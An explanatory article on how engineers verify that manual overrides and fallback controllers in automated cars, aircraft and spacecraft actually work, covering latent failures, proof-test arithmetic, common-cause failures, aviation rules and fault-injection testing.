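# Verifying manual override and fallback control in AI-run vehicles and spacecraft

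## What is a manual override, and what has to work for it to work?

A manual override lets a person take control of a vehicle from its automation or stop what the automation is doing. Examples include the brake pedal that switches off a car's cruise control, the button an airline pilot uses to disconnect the autopilot, and a command that a flight controller in Houston sends to a capsule in orbit. Software now steers cars, ships, aircraft and spacecraft for long stretches, and the people who approve such vehicles often count on somebody being able to step in. Engineers and operators have to test whether that person can, because most trips never require it.

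A fallback is the person, second controller or automatic stop that takes over when the main controller fails or reaches its limits. Manual overrides and fallbacks overlap, but either can occur without the other. A driver who grabs the wheel because she dislikes how close the car is to a lorry overrides a system that has not failed. When a main computer crashes and a backup takes over, that is a fallback no person asked for.

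For cars, the usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), written jointly by SAE International, an engineering standards body, and the International Organization for Standardization. SAE uses "fallback" more narrowly, to mean the response when something fails or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. Either the user resumes driving or brings the car to a safe stop, or the automated system makes the stop itself. SAE also treats driving and fallback as separate functions. A system that can handle a whole traffic jam alone may still be unable to perform the fallback when a sensor fails, so a long record of good driving is weak evidence that the fallback works.

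The safe state at the end of a fallback is the minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or return to the depot. Governments adopted UN rules for automated driving in June 2026. Judging by *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, those rules use "mitigated risk condition" for what seems to be the same idea.

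Aircraft and spacecraft have no safe state that is so easy to reach. An aeroplane has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft*, by four NASA flight directors (Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues, 2021), explains that Starliner's nearest equivalent during an approach is a parking orbit ahead of the station and below it.

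### Taking over, stopping and switching computers

Someone who takes control has to drive or fly the vehicle, which requires skill, a grasp of the situation and a full set of controls. Stopping the vehicle requires much less. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stands outside her car and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. If a dog runs into the way, she releases the button and the car stops. Switching to a backup computer may not require a person, and the backup doesn't have to let the vehicle finish its trip. In another SAE example, a computing module fails in a highly automated car, and a redundant module takes over to bring the car to a minimal risk condition.

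A stop can depend on the system that the person wants to stop. Some automated cars have no provision for a human driver, and SAE suggests that their passengers might pull an emergency lever. The automated driving system then steers to the shoulder if there is one or halts in its path. The lever is therefore useless if the driving system has lost its power or its computers. A maker can add what SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy, which brings the car to a controlled stop wherever it is. This is a function of the vehicle, not the driving system. SAE excludes it from its definition of fallback, but testers still have to check that it works with the driving computer disabled.

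### The override path, link by link

The override path consists of the displays, controls, software, power supplies and actuators (the motors, valves or thrusters that physically move something) that connect the person's decision to the vehicle's response. Before using the override, the person has to notice that something is wrong.

When a tyre bursts, the driver feels the car pull to one side and knows at once that something is wrong. A radar that has stopped detecting objects gives no such sign, so the automation has to issue a takeover request, a warning that a person must take control. SAE International, which calls this a "request to intervene", compares the person to someone who hears a telephone ring. She need not have been watching the telephone, but she has to be awake and able to turn her attention to it.

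The next step is the decision, which designers sometimes deliberately leave to people. If Starliner's cabin began leaking during launch, the commander or ground controllers would decide whether to abort, because the designers judged the abort sequence too complex and risky to start automatically. If the rocket were failing, a detection system on the rocket would trigger the abort, because a human response would come too late, according to Dempsey and colleagues.

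The person then uses a control, and the software has to give up its authority over the vehicle. In SAE's scheme, a car that still relies on a driver as its fallback disengages as soon as the driver asks, but a more highly automated car may delay. SAE's examples are a car in a tight curve, which hands back the steering gradually, and a car in a fast convoy with small gaps, which leaves the convoy first. Both delays are sensible, but they mean the driver gets control some time after pressing the button.

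Starliner's automation consists of sequencers, which are programs that work through a list of commands and wait at certain steps for a trigger, such as reaching a set distance from the station. Ground controllers have to exit the sequencers to perform some operations, then resume automatic control. Dempsey and colleagues say this is so complex that it is limited to quiet phases such as coasting.

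After the software releases control, the actuators have to receive power and respond, and a display has to show the result. A person who cannot see whether the override took effect may repeat the command or reverse one that was working.

Manual override worked only in part on Starliner's first orbital flight, which flew without a crew in December 2019 under conventional automation. A software error had started the mission clock about 11 hours before launch, so the computers treated the burn that would lift the capsule into a stable orbit as already past, and it did not take place as planned. Controllers in Houston had trained for this kind of problem and tried to command the burn manually. They needed several commands to synchronize the movement and pointing sequencers, but interference kept interrupting the satellite link, and they had not finished by ignition time. The capsule began firing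 its thrusters while still holding its solar panels towards the sun, and it burned propellant that it needed for docking. The controllers got it into a safe orbit but had to give up the visit to the station.

### Mechanical links and by-wire controls

The type of control determines how much of the path runs through software. In a mechanical link, a rod, cable or steering column joins the person's hand to the part that moves. The link remains if the computers fail, though it may be very heavy to use without power assistance. In a by-wire control, a sensor measures the position of the wheel, pedal or stick, a computer turns the measurement into a command, and an actuator carries it out. The computer's program can smooth, limit or discard the person's input. The automation that the person is trying to override may also depend on the same computer, wiring or power supply.

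The "manual" burn of 2019 was an extreme case of by-wire control. According to Dempsey and colleagues, the ground team calculates the direction and size of such a burn and sends the values to a special onboard sequence, and the sequencers issue the same commands as the ground team. People made the choice instead of the automation, but most of the steps after that stayed the same.

An inspector can examine a mechanical steering column for wear. With a by-wire system, she also needs to know what the software does with the control signal in every mode the vehicle can be in, and a software update may change that without changing any physical part.

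### Aboard, at the wheel or at a remote desk

Astronauts, pilots and ships' officers are crew members with training and procedures, and they are in danger themselves if the vehicle fails. NASA wanted its commercial capsules to have automated critical systems and a crew able to override the automation in every phase of flight. NASA's *HR-39*, a handbook page on software for crewed spacecraft, also calls for a craft that can make itself safe if the crew is incapacitated or the radio link fails.

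A driver usually has an ordinary licence and no special training, and her duties depend on the level of automation. SAE International defines six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything, and at Levels 1 and 2 the system handles steering, speed or both while the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4 the system also performs its own fallback, still under set conditions, and at Level 5 it does so wherever an ordinary driver could reasonably drive.

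The manufacturer assigns the SAE level based on design intent, not measurement. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who doesn't watch the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The level therefore identifies who is supposed to act as the fallback, but it is not evidence that the person can do so. At Level 4 and above, the manufacturer may even prevent occupants from taking over, to reduce the risk of a crash.

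A person supporting a vehicle remotely may be a driver or an assistant. A remote driver brakes and steers in real time and has the authority to overrule the automation. A remote assistant supplies information or suggests a course while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In SAE's example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. A company can therefore truthfully say that people support its driverless cars at all hours, even if none of those people can steer them.

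What an override can do depends on where the person using it is. Boeing had counted on Starliner's crew as one layer of protection against failures, but the 2019 flight had no crew. According to Dempsey and colleagues, Boeing mostly relied on ground controllers instead, which required a working radio link and enough time for somebody in Houston to notice a problem and respond. Where there was too little time, as with a computer failure close to the station, Boeing changed the software. The station's astronauts would also have watched the approach and could have commanded an abort.

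### What "AI-run" covers

Calling a controller "autonomous" or "automated" reveals little about how it works. NASA calls a spacecraft autonomous if it can operate without help from Earth, and a craft with entirely hand-written software can do that. SAE advises against the term "autonomous". Its automation levels don't depend on whether a vehicle uses artificial intelligence either, since airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been running at Level 4 for decades.

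Most spacecraft fly on conventional automation, which follows rules that programmers write and engineers can read. Starliner's sequencers, for example, run prepared steps. In 2021, Dempsey and colleagues described the use of artificial intelligence on spacecraft, meaning software that evaluates its surroundings and chooses its own next action, as limited. The software in robotaxis, the driverless cars that carry paying passengers, is partly learned. It combines conventional code with neural networks, trained on large amounts of data, that recognise what is around the car and help plan its path. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Korea Herald, cites an International Energy Agency count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, more than double the number a year before. A few experimental craft have flown with mainly learned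 controllers, in which a trained network issues the steering or thrust commands itself.

Most experience with overrides therefore comes from conventional systems. Much of it also applies to AI-run systems, because a brake actuator or a power supply can fail in the same way whatever kind of program sends the commands. It applies less well to noticing and deciding, where the person has to judge what the controller is about to do.

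### Five things that "the override works" can mean

A manufacturer or operator who says that the override works could be making any of five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. The vehicle has an override. A drawing or a look around the cabin settles this.
2. The override responds on the bench. An engineer operates the control in a laboratory, with real or simulated vehicle computers, and the right command comes out.
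3. It moves the vehicle in real conditions, with real loads, speeds, temperatures and radio interference.
4. The actual operators can use it. These are the crew on shift or the car's owner, who know less about the system than its designers do and may be tired or busy with something else.
5. It acts in time. Noticing, deciding, operating the control, the software's release and the actuator's movement each take time, and the sum has to be shorter than the fault-tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and the point at which it causes a hazard if nobody does anything.

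The last claim often has the least margin. SAE expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after a takeover request, and a car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 30 metres every second. Evidence for any of the five claims also goes out of date, since a standby part can fail unnoticed after the test.

A Starliner training session shows that an override can be present and responsive without giving its operators the result they want. In a simulated return to Earth, a failure meant that one step in the automatic sequence would not run correctly, so the flight controllers used a command that inhibited that single step. The command worked as designed, but the step contained the trigger that made later commands wait. Without the trigger, those commands ran immediately, one after another, until the sequencer reached the next condition that the capsule had not yet met.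 The controllers then had to manually undo re-entry settings that the capsule had adopted too early.

Dempsey and colleagues describe this as a single incident and give no figures for how often such incidents happened. It occurred in a simulator and did no harm. Still, these operators were unusually well placed to understand the software, because they had worked on its design and their own team kept the plain-English file that set out the sequence.

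## Why can an override be broken without anyone knowing?

Drivers use the brake pedal at almost every junction, so they notice on the same trip if the brakes weaken. But a backup steering motor may sit idle for the whole life of the car. If its wiring corrodes in the second year, the car drives as before, and nobody learns of the fault until the main motor fails and the backup does not take over.

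Engineers call such a hidden fault a latent failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of airliners, defines this as a failure "that is not detected or annunciated when it occurs". Somebody may find it through a proof test, a planned test that exercises the standby part to look for such faults. Otherwise it comes to light at the next demand, when the vehicle needs the part. Many computers also test themselves all the time, and a fault that sets off a warning light is not latent. A computer can check that a motor's circuit is intact, but somebody usually has to run the motor to find out whether it is jammed.

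Engineers worked out the arithmetic of latent failures for conventional automation, but it applies equally to the hardware of partly or mainly learned systems.

### The chance that a standby part is dead

Suppose a standby part fails at a constant rate λ (lambda), so that a working part has the same small chance of failing in every hour. If the part passes a test, the chance that it still works t hours later is e^(−λt), and the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt). The chance that it has failed is zero just after the test and rises until the next one, T hours later. Mechanics then repair any fault they find, and the chance starts rising from zero again.

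Nobody knows when a demand will come. If it is equally likely at any moment between two tests, the chance of finding the part dead is the average of that curve over the interval:

average chance = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

When λT is small, e^(−λT) is close to 1 − λT + (λT)²/2, so the whole expression is roughly λT/2. The same result can be reached without calculus. The part has about a λT chance of failing during the interval, and if it fails, on average it does so halfway through and stays broken for the other half.

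Take a part with λ = 0.00001 per hour, which means an average life of 100,000 hours, or a little over 11 years.

| Time between tests | Average chance that the part is dead | Chance at the end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| One month (730 hours) | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| One year (8,760 hours) | 4.3% | 8.4% |
| Ten years without a test | 33% | 58% |

The part has the same failure rate in every row. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles with yearly tests, the part would be dead in about 43 of them at any given moment, and the operator could not tell which ones. The approximation λT/2 is good enough for the first two rows, but for the third it gives 44%, which is too high because it ignores that a part can fail only once.

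### What the test leaves unchecked

The table assumes a perfect test. According to Rausand and Lundteigen in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, such a test must reproduce the conditions of a real demand, find every fault, and introduce no new ones, and repairs must leave the part as good as new. They consider these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough to reality.

Test coverage is the share of hidden faults that a test can reveal. A mechanic who presses an override button and sees the right signal on a screen has checked the switch, the wiring and some of the software, but not whether the actuator can move against a full load.

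Suppose the monthly test reveals 90% of the possible faults. The faults it misses account for a tenth of the failure rate, or 0.000001 per hour, and no test checks for them for ten years. A tenth of the rate over ten times the interval gives the same λT as a yearly test of the whole part, so these faults again give an average of 4.3%. The faults that the test can reveal add only 0.3%, for a total of about 4.6%. Running the same test weekly would hardly change the total. Adding one complete test a year to the monthly ones would reduce it to about 0.8%.

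*Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a guide by the industrial controls maker Yokogawa, contains a formula of the same form. It adds two λT/2 terms, where T is the test interval for faults that the test covers and the whole lifetime for the rest.

A complete test is not always possible. Engineers in the chemical industry often cannot upset a running process to see whether the safety system responds. For that reason, Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016) write in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* that it is too optimistic for many applications to assume that every test reveals every fault. Similarly, a launch crew can check the circuits of a capsule's solid-fuel escape rocket, but it cannot test-fire the rocket and then use it on the flight.

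A device with low proof test coverage can have fewer hidden failures than one with high coverage. Goble's *How to Calculate Proof Test Coverage* gives the example of a device whose dangerous failures add up to 100 units of failure rate. Its self-tests catch 90 of them. The proof test finds only 2 of the other 10, so its coverage is 20%, and 8 units stay hidden. A similar device with weaker self-tests gets a far better coverage figure from the same proof test, yet 18 units stay hidden. A buyer should therefore ask how much of the dangerous failure rate remains undetected after all the checks.

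### Two backups and one cause

A second backup should help a great deal. If two channels fail independently, the chance that both have failed t hours after a test is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval T. With yearly tests of the example part, the average is 0.26%, compared with 4.3% for a single channel. Squaring 4.3% would give 0.18%, which is too low because testing both channels on the same day makes their failure probabilities peak together, just before the next test. Testing them six months apart would lower the average to about 0.16%.

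Independence is a strong assumption. A common-cause failure is one fault or condition that disables both the main system and its backup, or in this case both backups. The usual model assigns a fraction β (beta) of the failure rate to causes that kill both channels at once:

average chance that both are dead ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

If β is 10%, the first term is 0.21% and the second is 0.44%, for a total of 0.65%. Shared failures make up a tenth of the failure rate but two thirds of the risk. Adding a third channel exposed to the same causes would not reduce the 0.44%. The total depends heavily on β, which is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. If β were 2%, the total would be 0.33%, and if it were 20%, the total would be about 1%.

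The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its examples of shared causes include a lost power supply, leaking fluid, a sensor that feeds several systems, and a maintenance mistake. Engineers look for such causes by checking each zone of the aircraft to see what lies next to what. They also consider outside events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, and check whether one design or manufacturing error could affect both channels.

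The fault that disables an override may also create the need for it. If the main controller fails because it has lost electrical power, and the override draws on the same supply, the override will not work when it is needed. The averages above do not cover this case, because they are calculated as if the need for the override were unrelated to whether it works. More frequent tests would not help either, since the supply may work normally until it fails.

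### When testing does harm

If λT/2 were the whole story, operators should test as often as they can. But a backup may be out of service while somebody tests it, and a vehicle that is running at the time has no backup for that period. If each test takes τ (tau) hours, the backup is unavailable for a fraction τ/T of the time, on top of the hidden faults:

total ≈ λT/2 + τ/T

The first term grows with the interval and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative, λ/2 − τ/T², to zero gives the best interval, T = √(2τ/λ). For the example part and a one-hour test, that is about 447 hours, or 19 days, and the backup is then unavailable about 0.45% of the time. Monthly tests are nearly as good, at 0.5%. Daily tests give 4.2%, almost as bad as yearly ones. This trade-off doesn't apply to tests on a parked car or a docked ship, because the backup isn't needed during the test.

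Mechanics can also damage what they test or forget to reconnect it. If one test in 200 leaves the backup dead until the next test, this adds 0.5 percentage points to the average share of time the backup is dead, however often it is tested. That is more than all the random faults between monthly tests add. For a similar reason, the FAA accepts a longer interval and a check in a proper workshop where frequent checks would require complex work on an aircraft between flights and raise the risk of mistakes.

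### How much a clean record proves

Engineers rarely know λ for a new override, so they may trigger it many times and count the failures. Suppose it works in all 300 trials. An override with a 1% chance of failure per trial would also pass all 300 about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. The result therefore supports only the claim that the chance of failure is below 1%, at 95% confidence.

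In general, after n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for n above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It takes 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%. One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

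The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the override would be needed. An engineer who presses the button 300 times in an afternoon on one freshly serviced vehicle learns something about the design but almost nothing about latent failures, because the parts have had no time to fail. To measure latent failures, she would have to try the override on many vehicles that are nearly due for their next test.

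She can also support a tighter limit by testing the override path as a whole instead of in pieces. If she tests five links separately, 300 times each without a failure, she can claim "below 1%" for each link, and the five limits add up to 5%. That sum is more pessimistic than 95% confidence requires, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the rule has this drawback whenever people combine probabilities. If she runs the whole path from end to end 300 times without a failure, she can claim "below 1%" for all five links together.

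### Faults that are there from the first day

All the calculations based on λ assume that faults arise at a steady rate, which is nearly true of many electronic parts in the middle of their lives. The FAA tells manufacturers to use the rate that holds after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in, and to work out replacement times for parts that would wear out in service. An actuator whose seals harden with age could therefore do worse over ten years than the 33% in the table.

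Software does not wear out, but a programming mistake is present in every copy from installation and has no effect until the vehicle meets the conditions that trigger it, as with the error that set Starliner's mission clock wrong in 2019. The chance that the override fails is then the chance that the emergency brings those conditions. Repeating a test with the same inputs will give the same pass each time. Two channels running the same program share the mistake, so β is 100% for that fault. A software update can also put a new fault into a whole fleet overnight, however recently the operator tested each vehicle.

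The FAA calls such mistakes errors, distinguishes them from failures, and leaves them out of failure-rate calculations. Engineers can look for errors in a simple device by testing everything it does. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex device, so it relies on development assurance, a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking that they are complete, and verifying that the design meets them. The process must be stricter when the possible consequences are more severe. It provides confidence in the design but doesn't produce a percentage, so if a manufacturer quotes "0.4%" for an override, that figure covers only the hardware.

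### How regulators use the arithmetic

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and engineers use it widely for factories and chemical plants. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes the λT/2 formula from the standard's 2001 edition. The formula applies only to low-demand functions, which people need at most once a year and at most twice as often as they test them. It therefore covers a launch abort but not a brake pedal that cancels cruise control several times a day. For functions in frequent use, engineers calculate dangerous failures per hour instead. The test interval has little influence in the standard's formulas for that rate, and researchers at the Norwegian university NTNU warn that some readers have wrongly concluded that the interval is unimportant.

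Low-demand functions fall into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 requires an average chance of failure below 10%, level 2 below 1%, and each further level is ten times stricter. On this measure alone, the example part reaches level 1 with yearly tests and level 2 with monthly ones, but it drops back to level 1 if the monthly test misses a tenth of the faults. *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, an article by the safety consultancy Risknowlogy, quotes a clause in IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, that requires the test frequency to be set by the calculation. To keep the example part below 1%, T must be under 2 × 0.01/0.00001, or 2,000 hours (about twelve weeks).

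Until 2024, FAA rules did not stop the agency from approving an airliner in which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe, although it had attached probabilities to aircraft system failures since 1982. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an FAA rule in force since 26 September 2024, changed this. The agency adopted it after accidents and incidents that it blamed partly on weak design standards for latent failures. European regulators had adopted similar criteria in January 2020. The American rule covers applications for approval of new designs, so most airliners in service today were approved under older requirements.

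A manufacturer must now eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical. These are latent failures that could combine with other specific failures or events to produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition. If the manufacturer cannot eliminate one, it must keep the exposure time short, which is the time between one confirmation that the part works and the next. The FAA prefers a monitor that alerts the crew, followed by self-tests at power-up or a pilot's check before the first flight of the day. It considers maintenance at long intervals the worst solution.

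One way to comply is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time at or below 1/1000. For the example part, that means a check every 100 hours. The 1/1000 limit applies to the chance that the part has failed by the end of the interval, so the average chance over the interval is half as large. The FAA first proposed making the limit a rule for every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would then apply no matter how many other failures had to occur as well to create a danger. The FAA moved it to the guidance as one acceptable method.

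The limit still applies where just two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding more protection is impractical. If one hidden failure is already present, the chance of catastrophe must be no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour. For any one active failure, the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with it must total no more than 1/1000.

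A worked example in the FAA guidance shows why an overall average is not enough. One part fails visibly at a rate of 0.0000001 per hour. A second part fails without anyone noticing at a rate of 0.000004 per hour and is checked every 1,000 hours. On a flight of two and a half hours, the chance of losing both is about one in a billion. The design still breaks the rule, because the probability that the second part has failed reaches 4 in 1,000 by the time of the check. A few aircraft would be flying one failure away from disaster while the fleet average looked excellent. To comply without a better part, the manufacturer would have to check the second part every 250 hours, which would lower that probability to 1 in 1,000.

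When the safety analysis depends on a periodic check, the check may become a certification maintenance requirement, a scheduled task the airline must carry out to keep the aircraft airworthy. A committee of experts decides which candidate checks become mandatory. Manufacturers had long set such tasks as industry practice, and since 2024 the FAA has required them to do so where necessary.

None of these calculations includes human error. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of errors by pilots or mechanics. If specialists judge that the crew will recognise the warning and can act on it without an excessive workload, the analysis may treat the crew's action as correct. In complex situations, the manufacturer may have to confirm that judgement in a simulator or in flight.

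## How is the takeover path tested before the vehicle enters service?

Operators can use failure rates and test intervals to estimate how often a standby part is likely to be dead, but not whether a working override will do its job when the main controller fails at speed. Engineers test that by fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault, in simulation or on real hardware, and recording how the vehicle and its operators respond. They freeze the main computer deliberately because a test driver could cover a great distance without seeing it freeze.

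### From a hazard to a test

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, recommends fault injection when a manufacturer combines the parts of a system and tests the whole. First, a hazard analysis lists the ways the system could hurt somebody, and safety requirements are drawn from that list. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch, 2025) gives the example that if the throttle and brake actuators fail together, the car must start an emergency deceleration and switch on its hazard lights. The car then needs another way to slow down, such as the parking brake, and the test has to exercise it.

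The engineer next decides where the fault occurs, what kind it is and when it starts. Simple formulas describe the common kinds. If h(t) is the healthy signal at time t, the faulty signal f(t) might be:

- stuck: f(t) = b, the same value whatever happens
- delayed: f(t) = h(t − d), the right value but d seconds late
- offset: f(t) = h(t) + b, always wrong by the same amount
- wrongly scaled: f(t) = g × h(t)
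- intermittent: the right value with probability p, otherwise zero or nothing

Setting b to zero in the first formula simulates a dead brake-pedal sensor, so the computer keeps reading "not pressed" when the driver presses the pedal. When a fault starts matters as much as what kind it is, because a steering fault that is harmless on a straight, empty road may put the car into a barrier on a bend.

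The engineer first records a drive without a fault, which Abboush and colleagues call the "golden run". She then repeats the same drive with a fault injected and compares the two recordings. In one test in their laboratory, the engineers scaled the speed sensor's signal wrongly and recorded engine speed, torque, temperature and the car's motion. The laboratory used conventional engine control rather than a learned driver. If the car breaches a requirement, the developers get a report and have to fix the problem.

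A correct response can still come too late, so the engineer also records when the fault began, when the system detected it and when the brakes or steering reacted. The engineer then compares those times with the fault-tolerant time interval.

### A stop from 100 km/h

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's help. When such a car has to stop itself, it should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

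If a car's main computer freezes at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) with a lorry standing 110 metres ahead, and the backup needs 0.2 seconds to detect the fault and 0.1 seconds to take over, the car travels about 8 metres before the backup starts braking. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes 27.8²/(2 × 4), or about 97 metres, so the car stops after about 105 metres, 5 metres short of the lorry.

Braking takes 96 of the 110 metres, so the backup has to start braking within the first 13.5 metres, which the car covers in 0.49 seconds. This is the fault-tolerant time interval if the hazard is taken to begin when braking at 4 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision. The backup uses 0.3 seconds of that interval, but a driver who has been doing something else could not take over in time.

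An engineer can now inject a second fault and see whether the margin survives.

| Second fault | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 m | Stops 5 m short |
| Messages arrive 0.1 s late | 108 m | Stops 2 m short |
| Messages arrive 0.2 s late | 110.3 m | Touches the lorry at about 6 km/h |
| Backup takes 0.5 s, not 0.2 s, to detect the freeze | 113 m | Hits it at about 18 km/h |
| Brakes deliver 3 m/s², not 4 | 137 m | Hits it at about 46 km/h |
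| Backup has no power | No braking | Hits it at 100 km/h |

Losing just over 5% of the braking force uses up the whole margin. In this example, weak brakes do more harm than a slow switch between computers, but a test that only times the switch would not detect them.

The regulation permits harder braking after a severe failure or when a collision is imminent, and at 8 m/s² the car would need only about 48 metres to stop. But the backup would have to detect the lorry, and a simple one that only holds the lane and brakes may not.

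Fault classification also matters because the car normally alerts the driver to take over and waits at least 10 seconds before starting to stop itself. It may start stopping immediately only after a severe failure, and the manufacturer declares which failures are severe. If the backup classified a frozen computer as a minor fault and waited, a car moving at 100 km/h would travel 278 metres in those 10 seconds.

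### Faults that test the override

The tests so far show whether the vehicle copes by itself. To test the override, someone must press the button, turn the wheel or step on the brake while the fault is present, and some of the faults must be in the override path itself. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) groups the faults that a Level 4 car must survive into sensing, computing, communication, power and actuation. An override also depends on the person's controls and display.

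| Injected fault | How the engineer causes it | What she checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen main computer | Halts the program but leaves the last command on the wires | The person's input replaces the old command |
| Lost power | Disconnects the main supply, then any supply that the override shares with the automation | The control, its computer and at least one set of brakes still work |
| Stuck actuator | Holds the steering motor or brake valve in one position | The person can still slow the car by another route |
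| Delayed messages | Holds each message back by a set time | The automation still lets go before the deadline |
| Dead switch or pedal sensor | Fixes the signal at "not pressed" | A second sensor or another control does the job, and a warning appears |
| False display | Shows "manual" while the automation is still steering, then the reverse | The person notices the mismatch from some other sign |

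A frozen computer can be harder to detect than a dead one because it may keep repeating its last message instead of going silent. The backup therefore can't rely on silence alone to detect a failure and has to check that the messages it receives are new.

The dead switch is easy to miss for a different reason. It gives the same signal as a working switch that nobody has touched, so the recording will match the golden run until somebody presses it. A tester who injects this fault and only watches the car drive will record a pass. The test bench that Abboush and colleagues used had a real steering wheel and pedals, and their fault targets included the accelerator-pedal sensor, so a person could at least have operated the controls during a fault.

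Protection against accidental use also delays a takeover. The UN regulation requires the off control to resist unintended presses, for example by needing a double or long press. If a driver has to hold a button for half a second, a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres before the automation registers the request. Drivers can also override by braking or steering, and each of these methods needs its own test.

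Researchers also inject faults into a learned controller's perception or its mission commands, as in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). These experiments test the automation's decisions more than a person's means of overriding them.

### Simulation, software, hardware and track

Engineers usually start with a simulation of the whole car, because they can repeat a crash thousands of times at no risk. They can then run the actual control program on an ordinary computer and feed it simulated signals. This finds logic errors, such as a mode that ignores the override button, but doesn't show how long the car's own processor will take to respond when it is busy.

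In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the car's real control computers run on a bench, connected to a simulator that sends them sensor signals and receives their commands in real time, so they respond as they would on the road. Abboush and colleagues injected faults by altering messages on the network between the computers, which let them leave the control software unchanged. If the brakes are simulated, though, a "stuck actuator" fault exists only in the simulator, and the test can't show whether a real valve would have moved.

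Engineers need a whole vehicle on a track to test the takeover path. The United Nations regulation requires the approval authority to test selected functions there on a car without failures, including situations in which the driver overrides the system. In separate tests, the authority must simulate a fault in at least one unit and cover matters that affect control of the car, such as the handover to the driver. Neither clause clearly requires using the override while a fault is present, so a careful authority would have to ask for that test.

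Cui, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VP-AutoTest* that closed tracks have fixed layouts and cover few functions, while tests on public roads are expensive and dangerous. Their platform puts real cars on a track among virtual traffic. One of its vehicles has a foam body and no occupants, so it suits tests that may end in a collision. When a person takes over from a car's automation, the platform can also keep the driving software running in simulation, so engineers can see whether the takeover was needed. Finding necessary takeovers that a person could not complete requires a different test, one that stresses the override path itself.

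### A language model that writes the tests

Preparing each faulty scenario for a hardware bench by hand takes long enough to limit how many a team can try. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses a language model to prepare them instead. The engineer supplies a driving scene, such as overtaking, and specifies the kind of fault, its starting point and its severity. The model writes a program for the scene that includes the fault's effects. A simulator then plays the scene to driving software running on the kind of small computer a car might carry.

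Yuan and Kurdahi trained the model on 600 combinations of scene and fault and kept 200 others for the evaluation. During training, they compared the model's scenes with runs that engineers had prepared by hand, and had the model correct scenes that failed to run or no longer tested what they were meant to test. They tried two driving systems. One used neural networks for perception and planning and a conventional controller for steering and speed. The other relied mainly on a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands.

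For the partly learned driver, 96% of the generated programs compiled and 93% of those ran to the end, so about 89 in every 100 were usable as tests. Before the extra training, the model produced about 55 usable tests in every 100.

The results were also similar to those of earlier tests on the same hardware. When a tenth of the camera frames were missing, the partly learned driver completed 94% of its car-following runs in the earlier tests and 92% in the generated ones. The two drivers' five tasks, each tested at four rates of frame loss, give 20 such pairs, and 19 of them differ by less than 4 percentage points. The exception is the hardest case, overtaking with a tenth of the frames missing. The generated tests were easier there, with the driver succeeding in 62% of runs, compared with 55% in the earlier tests.

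This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model learned from scenes that its developers had corrected against hand-prepared runs on that hardware, and because Yuan and Kurdahi had helped write up the earlier tests. A test by an independent team on a different test bench would be a better check.

They also flipped bits in the processors, and errors closer to the actuators did more damage. Failed runs were least common after errors in perception and most common after errors in the final control stage. In a by-wire car, the driver's commands may also pass through that final stage.

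Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that preparing one type of fault takes 12 hours by hand and 10 minutes with the model, which is 72 times faster. They assumed these figures rather than timing people at work. The saving is proportionally smaller when the time to run the tests is included. For 20 fault types and 1,000 runs of 12 minutes each, the total falls only from 440 hours to 203, because the runs take 200 hours either way. The estimate leaves out the work of training the model.

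All the injected faults were in sensors or processors, and none were in pedals, switches or displays. *FaultGene* therefore describes a quicker way to prepare tests but provides no evidence about any override.

### Measuring a fallback when nobody drives

Under ISO 26262, manufacturers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how likely the driver is to avoid the harm. The last rating, called controllability, runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). If most drivers could cope with a fault, the manufacturer may develop the relevant part under less strict requirements.

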